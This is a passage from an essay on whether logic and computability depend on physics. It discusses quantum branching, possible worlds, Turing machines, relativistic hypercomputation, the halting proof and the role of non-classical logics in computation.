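T(p or q) = T(p) + T(q) − T(p and q)

T(p) = T(p and q) + T(p and not-q).

Let p be "I will see 'up'", so that T(p) and T(not-p) are both 1/2. Replacing q with p in the third rule gives T(p) = T(p) + T(p and not-p), so T(p and not-p) is 0. The second rule then gives "p or not-p" the value 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1. The contradiction is therefore completely false and the instance of excluded middle is completely true, even though p and not-p are each only half true.

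The three-valued tables gave a different result because they assign an "and" statement the lower of its two parts' values. Łukasiewicz used the same rule in a logic with values between 0 and 1, where it would make "I will see 'up' and I will not" half true if "I will see 'up'" had the value 1/2. Sudbery avoids this by giving up truth tables. If p and not-p each have the value 1/2, "p and p" has the value 1/2 but "p and not-p" has the value 0. The value of an "and" statement therefore depends on how its parts are related.

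An "or" statement can therefore be true when neither part is, as in quantum logic. Sudbery thinks this is the right result for Aristotle's sea-battle. Following the logician Arthur Prior, he takes "either there will be a sea-battle tomorrow or there won't" to mean that tomorrow it will be true that there either is or is not one.

He concedes that very little of this is specific to quantum mechanics. To derive the rules, he has to assume that different histories do not interfere, which removes what is distinctively quantum about them. The same logic would suit any universe in which the future is open. The logic is also optional, because from the outside we can say that you see "up" in one branch and "down" in another, and both statements are plainly true. We need degrees of truth only if we ask about *the* future of someone who has several.

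### Branches as possible worlds

The philosopher Alastair Wilson avoids degrees of truth by treating the branches as always separate. In *The Nature of Contingency* (2020), some branches have pasts that match exactly up to a certain time, but they do not share a single past. You are in one of the branches, so "I will see 'up'" is already true or false, though you cannot know which. Wilson and Sudbery start from the same physics but reach different logics for the future because they disagree about whether the branches overlap.

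Wilson's main proposal is that the branches are the possible worlds: "[t]o be a metaphysically possible world is to be an Everett world" (quoted in Schoonen 2024, *What Everett Couldn't Know*). David Lewis had argued that all possible worlds are as real as ours, and that "actual" only refers to the speaker's own world. Most philosophers found this hard to believe, partly because nothing in science seemed to require it. Wilson assumes Everett's theory is true and gets the worlds from it. On this view, Schrödinger's cat could have survived if it survives in some branch, and something is necessary if it is true in every branch.

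On this view, a law of logic that holds in every branch is necessary, but so are the fundamental laws of quantum mechanics, which also hold in every branch. Baptiste Le Bihan, in a review of Wilson's *The Nature of Contingency*, explains that only laws that hold in some branches and not others are contingent, and that Wilson must deny that the whole collection of branches could have failed to exist. If Wilson is right, no universe could have had a different logic or obeyed Newton's laws at the fundamental level. His view therefore does not support the idea that logic is necessary in a way that physics is not.

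Critics usually object that Wilson leaves out too many possibilities. Another reviewer of *The Nature of Contingency*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, says that a multiverse with completely different laws seems genuinely possible. The review mentions the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that new universes form inside black holes, which arguably allows the laws to evolve. *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and the Metaphysics of Modality* (2021) adds that Wilson's version cannot account for the contingency of some claims about what is possible, and has counterintuitive implications about how many branches there could have been.

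Le Bihan is willing to give up such intuitions. Physicists persuaded us to abandon our intuitions about time when they accepted relativity, and he thinks they might do the same for possibility. But relativity replaced a false belief about our own universe, and experiments could support it. An experiment can show that quantum mechanics is true in our universe, but it is hard to see how one could show that a universe without it is impossible.

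Unless we accept Wilson's identification of branches with possible worlds, the branches are poor evidence about other universes. They all develop from one quantum state under one equation and differ only in their histories, such as whether an atom decayed or a cat lived. Even if we could visit every branch and found that classical logic worked in all of them, we would learn nothing about universes with other laws.

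We should not expect to find a branch where logic fails, either. On the many-worlds interpretation, only outcomes with an arrow of more than zero length happen, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that everything happens somewhere. In the quantum state space, "the cat is alive and not alive" corresponds to the origin alone, so the part of any state that it picks out has length zero. There would, however, be very rare branches in which random disturbances in people's brains and instruments spoiled every count of Wright's bowl of fruit in the same way, and the people there might stop believing that 7 + 5 = 12.

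## What computation needs from physics

People in those rare branches would miscount because something had disturbed their brains and instruments. All counting depends on physical things, such as brains, fingers or circuits, working properly. Physics therefore limits what anyone can calculate, even if it doesn't affect which answers are correct. A universe with different laws might have different limits.

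### Turing machines and two theses

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each instruction gives the current state, the symbol under the head, the symbol to write in its place, the next state, and whether to move one square left, one square right or not at all. A machine needs only three instructions to add one to a binary number, starting from the last digit.

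| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next state | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | carry | left |
| carry | 0 | 1 | halt | none |
| carry | blank | 1 | halt | none |

If the tape holds 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1. It then halts, leaving 1100 (twelve). Some machines never halt, such as one that moves right whatever it reads.

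Turing also designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine. We write the other machine's instructions on the universal machine's tape, followed by the input, and the universal machine carries them out. An ordinary computer is a universal machine except that its memory is limited.

Alonzo Church and Turing independently proposed what is now called the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a finite rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the "computers" of the time were people who did sums by rote. Such a rule has finitely many exact instructions, finishes in a finite number of steps, and requires no ingenuity and no tools except pencil and paper.

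The physical Church-Turing thesis is that no device can compute a function that Turing machines cannot. (A function assigns an answer to every input, as addition assigns 12 to 7 and 5.) A device might use a physical process that no clerk could imitate with a pencil. Piccinini (2011) points out in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* that the original arguments support only the thesis about what a clerk can compute by following rules. Only the physical thesis could be true in one universe and false in another.

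### Deutsch on why we can calculate

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, argues that calculators exist and we can do mental arithmetic because the laws of physics "happen to" permit physical models of addition and multiplication, and that neither logic nor mathematics explains this. These models are objects whose states we can label with numbers, and which change so that the final label is the right answer. If the laws did not permit such models, addition would be a non-computable function. Deutsch thinks we might still know of it and use it in proofs, but could not work out a sum.

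That last possibility is hard to imagine. To write a proof, people must put marks in order and tell them apart, and anyone who can do that can add small numbers by making strokes. But the argument works well for larger calculations. In a universe where no record lasted more than a minute, people might add 2 and 3 but never multiply a pair of 100-digit numbers.

Deutsch also restates the Church-Turing thesis as the physical principle that a single universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He compares this to the third law of thermodynamics, which implies that no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No experiment could refute either principle directly, but a theory that contradicted one might pass every test.

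For example, a theory might predict that a device can determine, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever halt. Physicists could test it by running the same programs on ordinary computers. If a program halted after the device had indicated that it never would, that would refute the theory. They could not confirm every "never halts" result this way, but they might trust the device because the theory had succeeded elsewhere. Deutsch sees nothing inconsistent in such a theory, so he takes the physical thesis to be empirical.

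### The square root of NOT

In *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999) describe a gate that seems logically impossible. Passing a bit through two of these gates in a row has the same effect as a NOT gate, which changes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, but passing it through only one does not.

A deterministic gate can do only four things with a single bit: keep it, change it, always output 0, or always output 1. None of these gives NOT when used twice. A gate that chooses at random does not help either. If it keeps or changes the bit with equal probability, an input of 0 can come back as 0 after two uses by staying the same twice or changing twice. Each has probability 1/4, so the chance of getting 0 back is 1/2, whereas NOT requires that chance to be zero.

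Yet a half-silvered mirror does this. A photon arrives along one of two paths, labelled 0 and 1. After one mirror, detectors find it on each path half the time. After two suitably arranged mirrors, a photon that came in on path 0 always leaves on path 1.

In quantum mechanics, each change has an amplitude, a number whose squared magnitude gives the change's probability. This gate has the following matrix, where i is the square root of −1.

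| One gate | to 0 | to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | i/√2 | 1/√2 |
| from 1 | 1/√2 | i/√2 |

Each amplitude has a squared magnitude of 1/2, so one gate gives random results. To multiply the matrix by itself, we multiply the amplitudes along each route through two gates and then add the routes:

0 to 0: (i/√2)(i/√2) + (1/√2)(1/√2) = −1/2 + 1/2 = 0

0 to 1: (i/√2)(1/√2) + (1/√2)(i/√2) = i/2 + i/2 = i

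The calculations for an input of 1 are the same with the labels swapped.

| Two gates | to 0 | to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0 | i |
| from 1 | i | 0 |

The squared magnitude of i is 1, so the bit always changes. Probabilities can only add up, but amplitudes can cancel.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that logicians may now add the square root of NOT to their logical operations, because a physical model of it exists. But the gate is not a counterexample to any classical law. It is still true that no rule for turning 0s and 1s into 0s and 1s gives NOT when used twice. The photon between the mirrors can also be in a superposition of the two paths, so it has more than two possible states. Even a dial with four positions has a kind of square root of NOT, since two quarter-turns take the pointer from top to bottom.

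Such gates do make some calculations cheaper. Suppose f is a function from one bit to one bit, and we want to know whether f(0) and f(1) are the same. An ordinary computer must evaluate f twice. Instead, we can put a device that evaluates f between two of these gates. It multiplies the amplitude on path 0 by (−1)^f(0) and the amplitude on path 1 by (−1)^f(1). The amplitude for going from 0 to 0 is then

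½((−1)^f(1) − (−1)^f(0)).

This is 0 if f(0) = f(1) and either 1 or −1 if they differ, so one evaluation of f is enough to tell whether they are equal. In 1994 Peter Shor used interference in a more elaborate way to design a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers.

None of this allows a quantum computer to compute a function that Turing machines cannot. A calculation with finitely many gates has finitely many routes, and if the numbers in the gates' matrices are computable, a Turing machine can calculate the amplitude of every route and add them up. With 300 gates that each offer two options, there could be about 10^90 routes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Turing machine would be too slow to be practical, but it would finish if given enough time and tape.

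### What a universe must supply

A universe in which anyone can compute needs at least three things:

- states that last and that differ enough to tell apart
- changes that depend on those states
- as much memory as a calculation requires

The second requirement excludes many things that merely go through a suitable series of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to act like a NOT gate whose output is fed back in as input. But a real gate's output depends on its input, while the rock's changes depend on the sun. If the rock had started at the same temperature in the evening, it would have cooled.

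Without the third requirement, unlimited memory, a machine is only a finite automaton, which is much weaker than a Turing machine. For example, no machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, for strings of every length, whether a row of As is followed by an equally long row of Bs. If our universe can supply only a finite amount of memory, nobody can build a true universal machine here.

Laws very different from ours can meet all three requirements. In 1970 the mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which has no gravity, energy or quantum mechanics. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

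A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. A larger pattern called a glider gun emits a glider every thirty steps. If a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0, a stream of gliders can carry a message. When the message crosses the regular stream from a gun so that gliders which meet destroy each other, the gun's gliders get through only where the message has a gap, which makes the crossing a NOT gate. Conway and his co-authors published a proof in 1982 that such parts can form a universal computer, and Paul Rendell later built a working Turing machine on the grid.

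Creatures made of such patterns could compute every function a Turing machine can, and no others, because a Turing machine can simulate any finite pattern step by step. Neither they nor we could write a program that determines, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually die, even though the laws of their universe fit into one sentence.

Deutsch and colleagues claim that classical systems are too chaotic for digital computation, and that real Turing machines were therefore "secretly quantum-mechanical all along". That may be true of systems of Newtonian particles. But the Game of Life has stable states without quantum mechanics, so computation needs a universe with some source of stability, which doesn't have to be quantum mechanics.

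Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that machines with discrete parts can compute only what Turing machines can, as long as there is a lower limit on the size of the parts and an upper limit on how fast influences travel between them. The Game of Life has both limits, since nothing is smaller than a cell and no influence travels more than one cell per step. The argument applies to a wide range of universes because Gandy's conditions do not depend on particular forces or particles.

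A universe without those limits might allow more computation. In 2001 E. B. Davies described a machine for a Newtonian universe with endlessly divisible matter. It does some work and then builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which does the same. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages take twice as long as the first. Nobody could build this machine in our universe, because our matter consists of atoms.

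### An endless computation with a finite wait

Relativity suggests another method, since different amounts of time can pass for two travellers between the same two meetings. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir describe a story that the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky told in 1987. A mathematician who wants to know whether Fermat's last theorem is true goes into orbit while his students, then their students, and so on, check one case after another. If he travels in the right way, endless generations can pass on Earth during his lifetime.

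Some solutions to Einstein's equations of general relativity allow this without extreme acceleration. A Malament-Hogarth spacetime contains a path along which infinite time passes, yet the whole path lies in the past of a single event. An observer can reach that event after a finite time on her own watch. A computer on the path can send her a signal at any stage of its work, and the signal will arrive by the time she gets there.

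In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi place the computer in orbit around a slowly rotating black hole. The observer falls in, avoids the ring-shaped singularity, and reaches the required event at an inner horizon. If the black hole had no rotation or charge, she would hit the singularity before the later signals could reach her.

To find out whether a program halts, they do the following:

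1. The observer and the computer start together with copies of the program and its input. She writes down "never halts" as a provisional answer.
2. She falls into the black hole while the computer runs the program.
3. If the program halts, the computer sends her a signal. Otherwise it keeps running.
4. If she receives the signal, she changes her answer to "halts". She can then run her own copy to get the output, knowing that it will finish.
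5. If no signal has arrived when she reaches the inner horizon, she keeps the answer "never halts".

Ordinary waiting can't show that a program will never halt, because one that has run for a million years might still halt tomorrow. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes how the machine could test Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine checks the even numbers in order and signals if it finds an exception. If the observer receives no signal, the conjecture is true.

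### The physical objections

John Earman and John Norton objected in 1993 that the signals might destroy the observer. As she nears the inner horizon, light from outside reaches her with ever greater energy. Etesi and Németi suggest that the computer could compensate for this when it prepares its signal, but it could not adjust starlight or anything else that falls in.

Such disturbances could also destabilize the horizon. *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024* (2024) estimates that this instability develops in roughly the time light takes to cross the hole, fast enough to matter for real black holes. According to *Towards a Non-singular Paradigm of Black Hole Physics* (2025), it occurs with or without quantum effects. So rotating black holes would be unsafe for this purpose even in a universe with general relativity but no quantum mechanics, though other Malament-Hogarth spacetimes might be safe.

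Endless time is useful only if the computer also has unlimited memory. A computer with fixed memory can be in only finitely many configurations, so a program running on it must either halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself for ever. An ordinary computer with enough extra memory could detect which happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Tim Button's objection that a machine with unlimited parts, running for an infinite time, is certain to malfunction. If the transmitter failed, the observer would wrongly conclude that the program never halts.

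Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent infinite speed-ups altogether. Even without black holes, an observer can gain time by accelerating while her computer coasts between their two meetings. Quantum theory predicts that she will feel heat in proportion to her acceleration. If she can survive a temperature T, and a time τ passes for her, the factor α by which she speeds up the computer obeys

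ln α ≤ πTτ

in units where the basic constants equal 1. At room temperature, one second allows a factor of up to *e* (about 2.72) to the power of 120 trillion. This is far more than anyone could need for practical purposes, but it is finite, and no finite factor is enough to settle every halting question. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several curved spacetimes and conclude that physics rules out this kind of computer. They assume that the observer has a body, and they leave aside an "observer" who consists only of information travelling as light.

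### What physics can change

Etesi and Németi claim only that general relativity without quantum theory allows their device. They want to show that what is computable depends on the background physics. Objections to the device based on other parts of our physics support that point.

Piccinini's distinction between bold and modest theses helps specify what depends on physics. The bold thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any physical process. If atoms decay at random, this is probably false. Suppose we write 1 for every second in which some atom in a sample decays and 0 for every other second. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, but more infinite strings of 0s and 1s, so a random infinite string would almost certainly match no program's output. Yet nobody can use the decays to answer a question chosen in advance.

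The modest thesis covers only processes that people could use in that way. They must be able to build a reliable device, choose its input, read its output and repeat the process, and an independent rule must determine which output is correct. A relativistic computer that met these conditions would refute the modest thesis, but nobody has shown that one could meet them. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that we do not yet know whether either thesis is true. They add that, on a strict definition, the relativistic device does not compute, because no algorithm includes a step after infinitely many others, but the observer would still have her answer.

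Physics cannot change Turing's theorem that no Turing machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. The observer near the black hole would not be a counterexample, because she and her computer do not form a Turing machine. Deutsch and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement that nobody can build machines with certain properties, but that conclusion also requires the physical Church-Turing thesis, which could be false in another universe.

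Etesi and Németi point out another limit that does not depend on physics. If every device has a finite description in English, there are no more devices than whole numbers, but there are more functions than whole numbers. So in any universe where this condition holds, there are functions that no device can compute.

A program's result also doesn't depend on whether anyone can run it. The three instructions for adding one to a binary number turn 1011 into 1100 even if no universe contains a tape. In Egan's stories, however, physical processes determine the result.

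### Whether proof depends on physics

Deutsch and colleagues agree that mathematical truth does not depend on physics, but say that our knowledge of it "depends entirely on our knowledge of the laws of physics". A traditional proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. An ordinary computer can print its work in this form. A quantum computer cannot record which route it takes without spoiling the interference its computation relies on, and a written version of its calculation might fill the observable universe many times over. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that we should regard the physical process of computation as the proof.

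Quantum mechanics affects which proofs we can find or carry out, and so what we can know, but not which proofs exist in the sense of valid lists of statements. A Turing machine can imitate any quantum computation, so there is a list that justifies the computation's result, though nobody may ever be able to write it down. In a universe without quantum interference, people might never discover the factors of some enormous number, although anyone who guessed them could check them by multiplying.

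Even our knowledge depends more on the laws of physics than on whether we know those laws. To check his proofs, Euclid's readers needed the ink to stay where it was, but they did not need a correct theory of ink, eyes or brains.

Deutsch argued in 1985 that we trust calculators because we believe the physical theory behind their design, since checking one machine against another could go on forever. But engineers use arithmetic to work out what that theory predicts, so the theory cannot be our only reason to trust arithmetic. Agreement between an abacus and an electronic calculator is also good evidence that both are right, because they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

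The relativistic computer is a better example for Deutsch's argument. Etesi and Németi imagine it deriving the theorems of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, one after another, and sending a signal if it finds a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Yet an observer who received no signal could conclude that ZFC is consistent. Physics would then have let her learn something that cannot be proved from those axioms.

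She would have something more like an excellent experimental result than a proof, because she would be relying on general relativity and on a transmitter that had to keep working for an infinite time. If ZFC were inconsistent and the transmitter had broken, she would hear nothing, just as she would if ZFC were consistent, and anyone who later derived the contradiction on paper could show that she was wrong.

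## What computation needs from logic

The observer at the black hole takes silence to mean that the program never halts. She assumes that a program that halts does not also run forever, and that assumption does not follow from any law of physics. Some writers have nevertheless proposed that all universes have computation in common. If computation did not need logic, even universes with different logics might share it.

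### Universes as programs and as structures

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who runs every possible universe on one computer. He counts a universe as possible if it is computable, meaning that it changes in discrete steps and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. The computer switches between programs, giving half of its steps to the first program in an alphabetical list, half of the remaining steps to the second, and so on, so it eventually reaches every step of every universe. The inhabitants notice no interruptions because their clocks stop whenever their program does.

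None of Schmidhuber's computable universes contains a true contradiction. A Turing machine leaves exactly one symbol in each square, so every bit of a universe's history is 0 or 1 and never both. Schmidhuber mentions inconsistency only when he notes that people in a computable universe sometimes discuss inconsistent worlds. Such talk, he writes, "does not violate the consistency of the processes underlying it". "Sylvan's Box", for example, is a consistent string of letters about an inconsistent box. But his definition of "possible" excludes the box itself without giving an argument against it.

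Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, starts from mathematical structures instead of programs. He defines a structure as a collection of abstract things with relations between them. He thinks that our universe is such a structure and that every other structure is equally real. He then adds the computable universe hypothesis, which limits the real structures to those whose relations a program can work out in a finite number of steps. The program only has to compute these relations, whereas Schmidhuber's programs run through a universe's history from beginning to end.

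Tegmark assumes classical logic at two points. First, he accepts the mathematician David Hilbert's dictum that "mathematical existence is merely freedom from contradiction", and he warns that if someone derived 0 = 1 from the axioms of number theory, every other statement would follow too (the principle of explosion). Second, he represents many relations by functions that give 1 when the relation holds and 0 when it does not. Because a function gives only one value for each input, such a relation cannot both hold and not hold for the same input.

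Tegmark's multiverse could perhaps include other logics as further structures. The three-valued truth tables of Priest's LP form a finite structure, so the multiverse contains them alongside the two-valued tables. This adds no contradictory universe, because the facts about the structure are consistent even if we read the third value, M, as "both true and false". For example, "and" takes M and M to M, and it does not also fail to do so.

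The physicist Don Page objected that contradictory mathematical structures cannot all exist, since one might contain spacetime and another might not. Tegmark replied that a structure is not a statement, so these are two different universes rather than a contradiction. The reply is sound because facts about separate universes do not conflict, just as a live cat in one quantum branch does not contradict a dead cat in another.

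Neither proposal gives a reason to think that a universe must be computable. Schmidhuber assumes it. Tegmark admits that nearly every successful theory in physics conflicts with his hypothesis, because these theories use real numbers, and a typical real number takes infinitely many bits to specify. He suggests that physicists might recover the apparent continuum from something discrete.

### Where "computable" depends on "or"

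Logic also affects which relations we may call computable. One of Tegmark's examples is the relation "there are twin primes larger than n", where twin primes are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A program can search upwards from n and stop when it finds a pair, but if there are no more pairs, it will never stop. When Tegmark wrote, nobody knew of a program guaranteed to give the right answer for every n, and he left open whether one existed.

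By classical logic, one does:

1. Either there are infinitely many twin primes or there is a largest pair.
2. If there are infinitely many, a program that prints "yes" for every n is always right.
3. If there is a largest pair, and its smaller member is N, a program that prints "yes" for every n below N and "no" for the rest is always right.
4. So some program that always halts gives the right answers.

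We cannot tell from the argument which program this is. An intuitionist, who does not accept excluded middle, objects to line 1 because she thinks a proof of "p or q" must show which of the two holds. *Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) illustrates her view with Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Gondoliers*. Casilda is told that she is married to one of two gondoliers, but nobody can say which. An intuitionist would not accept this claim until somebody identified the husband, who turns out to be a third man.

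Classical mathematicians and intuitionists agree about what each program prints, but they disagree about whether line 4 has a proof, and so about what we may include among Tegmark's computable structures.

### The halting proof

Turing's theorem that no machine can answer every halting question can be proved by contradiction. The proof below follows Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002), with D standing for the last machine he constructs.

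1. Suppose that there is a machine H that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly. It prints 1 if the program halts on that input and 0 if it does not.
2. From H we can build another machine, D. Given a program p, D uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text. If H prints 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H prints 0, D halts.
3. So D halts on p exactly when p does not halt on its own text.
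4. D has a text too. So D halts on its own text exactly when D does not halt on its own text.
5. If D halts on its own text, then by line 4 it does not. So it does not.
6. But then, by line 4 again, it does.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so there is no such machine as H.

Line 7 uses the law of non-contradiction to reject H, because D would both halt and not halt. Someone who reasons with LP can accept the first six lines and reject the seventh, holding that H exists and that D both halts and does not halt.

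Meadows and Weber (2016), in *Computation in Non-Classical Foundations?*, mention such a machine and note that some theories might allow it, perhaps by treating it as non-deterministic. Treating it that way would remove the contradiction instead of accepting it, because a machine can halt on some runs and not on others without contradiction.

D halts if it is in its halting state at some step, and does not halt if it is outside that state at every step. So if D did both, there would be a step at which D was both in its halting state and not in it. If we connected D to a lamp that is lit exactly when D has halted, the lamp would be both lit and unlit.

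This makes D a worse candidate for a true contradiction than the Liar, although the two arguments have the same form. In 1969 William Lawvere found a common pattern in many such arguments, and *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* applies it to both the semantic paradoxes and computability theory. But we have to account for the Liar sentence because anyone can write it down, whereas nobody has H, and we cannot build D without it. We therefore lose nothing by denying that either H or D exists.

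We can also use the proof to test a particular machine. Suppose an engineer gives us a machine that she believes is H. We build D from it and ask the machine whether D halts when run on its own text. If the machine prints 1, D loops, and if it prints 0, D halts, so either answer is wrong. If it never answers, it also fails. A defender could still claim that the wrong answer is also right, but she would have to say this about a D that had visibly stopped.

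An intuitionist accepts the whole proof. To her, proving "not p" means showing that p leads to a contradiction, and lines 5 and 7 do this. The proof never relies on the assumption that D either halts or does not.

Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it halts. A classical mathematician still holds that every program either halts or does not. A constructive mathematician accepts Turing's theorem, but she requires a proof of that claim to supply a method for finding out which. If a Turing machine can carry out every such method, then Turing's theorem rules this one out, and she must deny that every program either halts or does not. She is not claiming that some particular program neither halts nor fails to halt, which would be a contradiction.

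On any of these views, the halting function is what Ord calls semi-computable, because if a program halts, we can find that out by running it.

### Sylvan and Copeland's diagonal function

Richard Sylvan, whose farm is the setting of Priest's story, thought that what is computable depends on which logic we use. He drafted an essay arguing this in November 1995, seven months before his death. Jack Copeland reorganised and expanded it, sharpening the arguments, including those he disagreed with, and it was published as *Computability is Logic-Relative* (Sylvan and Copeland 2000). The essay also sketches what Sylvan called "dialethic computing machines".

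Meadows and Weber set out its central argument. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on be a list of all the computable functions that take one number. Define a new function by

g(z) = f_z(z) + 1.

Suppose f₀ always returns 5, f₁ returns its input, and f₂ squares its input. To find g(2), we apply f₂ to 2 and add 1, so g(2) = 2² + 1 = 5.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | **5** | 5 | 5 |
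| f₁ | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| g | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The function g differs from each function on the list for at least one input. Yet g seems computable, since we have just explained how to compute it, so it should be on the list as some f_k. Then g(k) = f_k(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1. Sylvan and Copeland infer that there are "more algorithmic functions than all algorithmic functions" and suggest that some number may equal its own successor.

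The standard reply is that some procedures give no output. If the list includes every program, then it includes a program for g, at number k. When we run that program on k, it must first compute f_k(k), which is g(k) again, so it repeats this step forever and never adds 1. Therefore g(k) has no value, and we have not found a number that equals its successor.

Someone might then restrict the list to functions that give an output for every input, so that g would always have a value. The orthodox answer to this is that no program could produce the list, because g would then be on it, which would be a contradiction. This second answer relies on the law of non-contradiction, as line 7 of the halting proof does, and Sylvan could reject it. The first answer doesn't rely on that law, because we can trace the program and see why it never finishes.

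The early history of lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church invented, supports the orthodox reply. Church first designed it as a logic, but his students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser found that it was inconsistent. It still works well if it is used only to compute. Wadler points out that applying a function to itself, which leads to paradox in a logic, leads to computations that never end when the calculus is used this way.

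We can describe a number that equals its successor in a seemingly consistent way. We take the ordinary numbers and merge all those from some enormous N onwards into one object. The merged object keeps every property that any of those numbers had. "N = N + 1" is then true because both names refer to the same object, and "N ≠ N + 1" is also true. Arithmetic on small numbers is unaffected, and 0 = 1 does not follow. But this would help Sylvan only if g(k) were such a number, and the program for g never produces a number.

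### Three Turings

The best evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is that very different definitions of computability define the same functions. Meadows and Weber illustrate this with Turing machines and register machines. A register machine moves stones between buckets. A Turing machine can record buckets of two, five and seven stones as groups of two, five and seven strokes on its tape, separated by gaps. In the other direction, we can read a tape as a binary number, such as 1101101, and put that many stones, 109, in a bucket. Using these translations, every program for one kind of machine has an equivalent program for the other.

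Mathematicians prove such results informally, but Meadows and Weber think the proofs rely on classical logic and standard set theory. They imagine three worlds in which different logics became orthodox in the twentieth century: classical logic in the first, fuzzy logic (where truth comes in degrees) in the second, and intuitionistic logic in the third. Each world has its own Alan Turing, who defines computation in the terms he was taught. We can ask whether all the definitions in one of these worlds agree as seen from outside, whether its inhabitants can prove that they agree, and whether they can represent what the other Turings are doing.

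The difficulty is that the words in these questions may change their meaning between frameworks, where a framework is a logic together with a basic theory of mathematical objects. Meadows and Weber give these examples:

- *Set.* In some logics "p" is not equivalent to "p and p", because a proof may use each assumption only once. We then cannot prove that a set is identical to its overlap with itself.
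- *Function.* Mathematicians build functions from ordered pairs. In the same logics, two definitions of an ordered pair that are classically interchangeable stop being equivalent, so there may be two kinds of function.
- *Number.* In an arithmetic based on relevant logic, which is paraconsistent, it is always true that 1 ≠ 2, but it may also be true that 1 = 2.

Even what counts as a program can depend on the logic used. A Turing machine must not give two different outputs for the same input. In some dialetheic set theories, an object can differ from itself, so an inconsistent program might technically satisfy this rule.

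A classical logician might say that such people are not talking about sets or numbers. Meadows and Weber resist this because it turns a real dispute into a verbal one. They are just as critical of non-classical logicians who use classical set theory to explain their own systems and then propose to discard it. If the explanations need classical logic, these logicians are not entitled to them, and if they don't, the classical set theory was unnecessary.

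To find out when two frameworks can be compared, Meadows and Weber start with two set theorists who share classical logic and disagree only about whether a certain enormous infinite set exists. The believer can build a model of the sceptic's theory, but this will not impress the sceptic, who thinks the model belongs to a false theory. Meadows and Weber also note that the trivial theory, in which every statement is true, contains every other theory. They conclude that we should compare two frameworks using only objects that both accept.

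They therefore look for the least demanding way to describe a kind of computing machine. Three whole numbers are enough to encode the rules for writing a machine's instructions, the rules for carrying them out, and the construction of its tape. So two frameworks may differ on arbitrary sets, and even on which real numbers exist, but both must at least be able to express statements about whole numbers and computation. Both should also prove the same statements of the form "some number passes this mechanical test", such as "this program halts".

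Some frameworks do not meet even these conditions. Ultrafinitists deny that there are arbitrarily large numbers, and Meadows and Weber say that on their view every program halts. In such frameworks, "computation" may mean something else.

They conclude that absolute questions about computation in different frameworks have no general answer. Following David Lewis's account of possible worlds, they suggest looking in each framework for the nearest counterparts of our numbers and machines. Frameworks that largely agree about the whole numbers form clusters and can be compared within them, but very distant clusters are too different to compare. They also contrast "colonial charity", which means reinterpreting other people's theories so that they come out true by our standards, with courtesy, which means taking those people at their word even if this makes them wrong.

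This argument is persuasive about theories of computation, but it matters less for computing itself. Suppose the three Turings shared one set of buckets and followed the same list of instructions. They would move the same stones, and if one stopped, the others would stop at the same time. They would disagree about general claims, such as the claim that every program either halts or does not. The three worlds also differ only in what their logicians believe, so stones need not be partly in their buckets in a world that adopted fuzzy logic.

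The requirement to agree about which programs halt also excludes the most interesting case, a universe in which D both halts and does not halt. A classical logician could not accept what people there proved about D, so by Meadows and Weber's standard the two sides would have too little in common to compare.

### What counts as a finite number of steps

People who agree about logic may still disagree about whether a machine halts, because "halts" means "stops after a finite number of steps", and the usual axioms for arithmetic, Peano arithmetic (PA), do not fix what "finite" means. We can see this with a machine that checks every proof from PA in turn and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1.

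1. If PA is consistent, the machine never halts.
2. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, we cannot prove this from PA alone.
3. So if we add the statement "the machine halts" to PA, the result is still consistent.
4. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has a model, which is a structure in which all its statements are true.
5. In this model, there is a number c such that the machine halts at step c.

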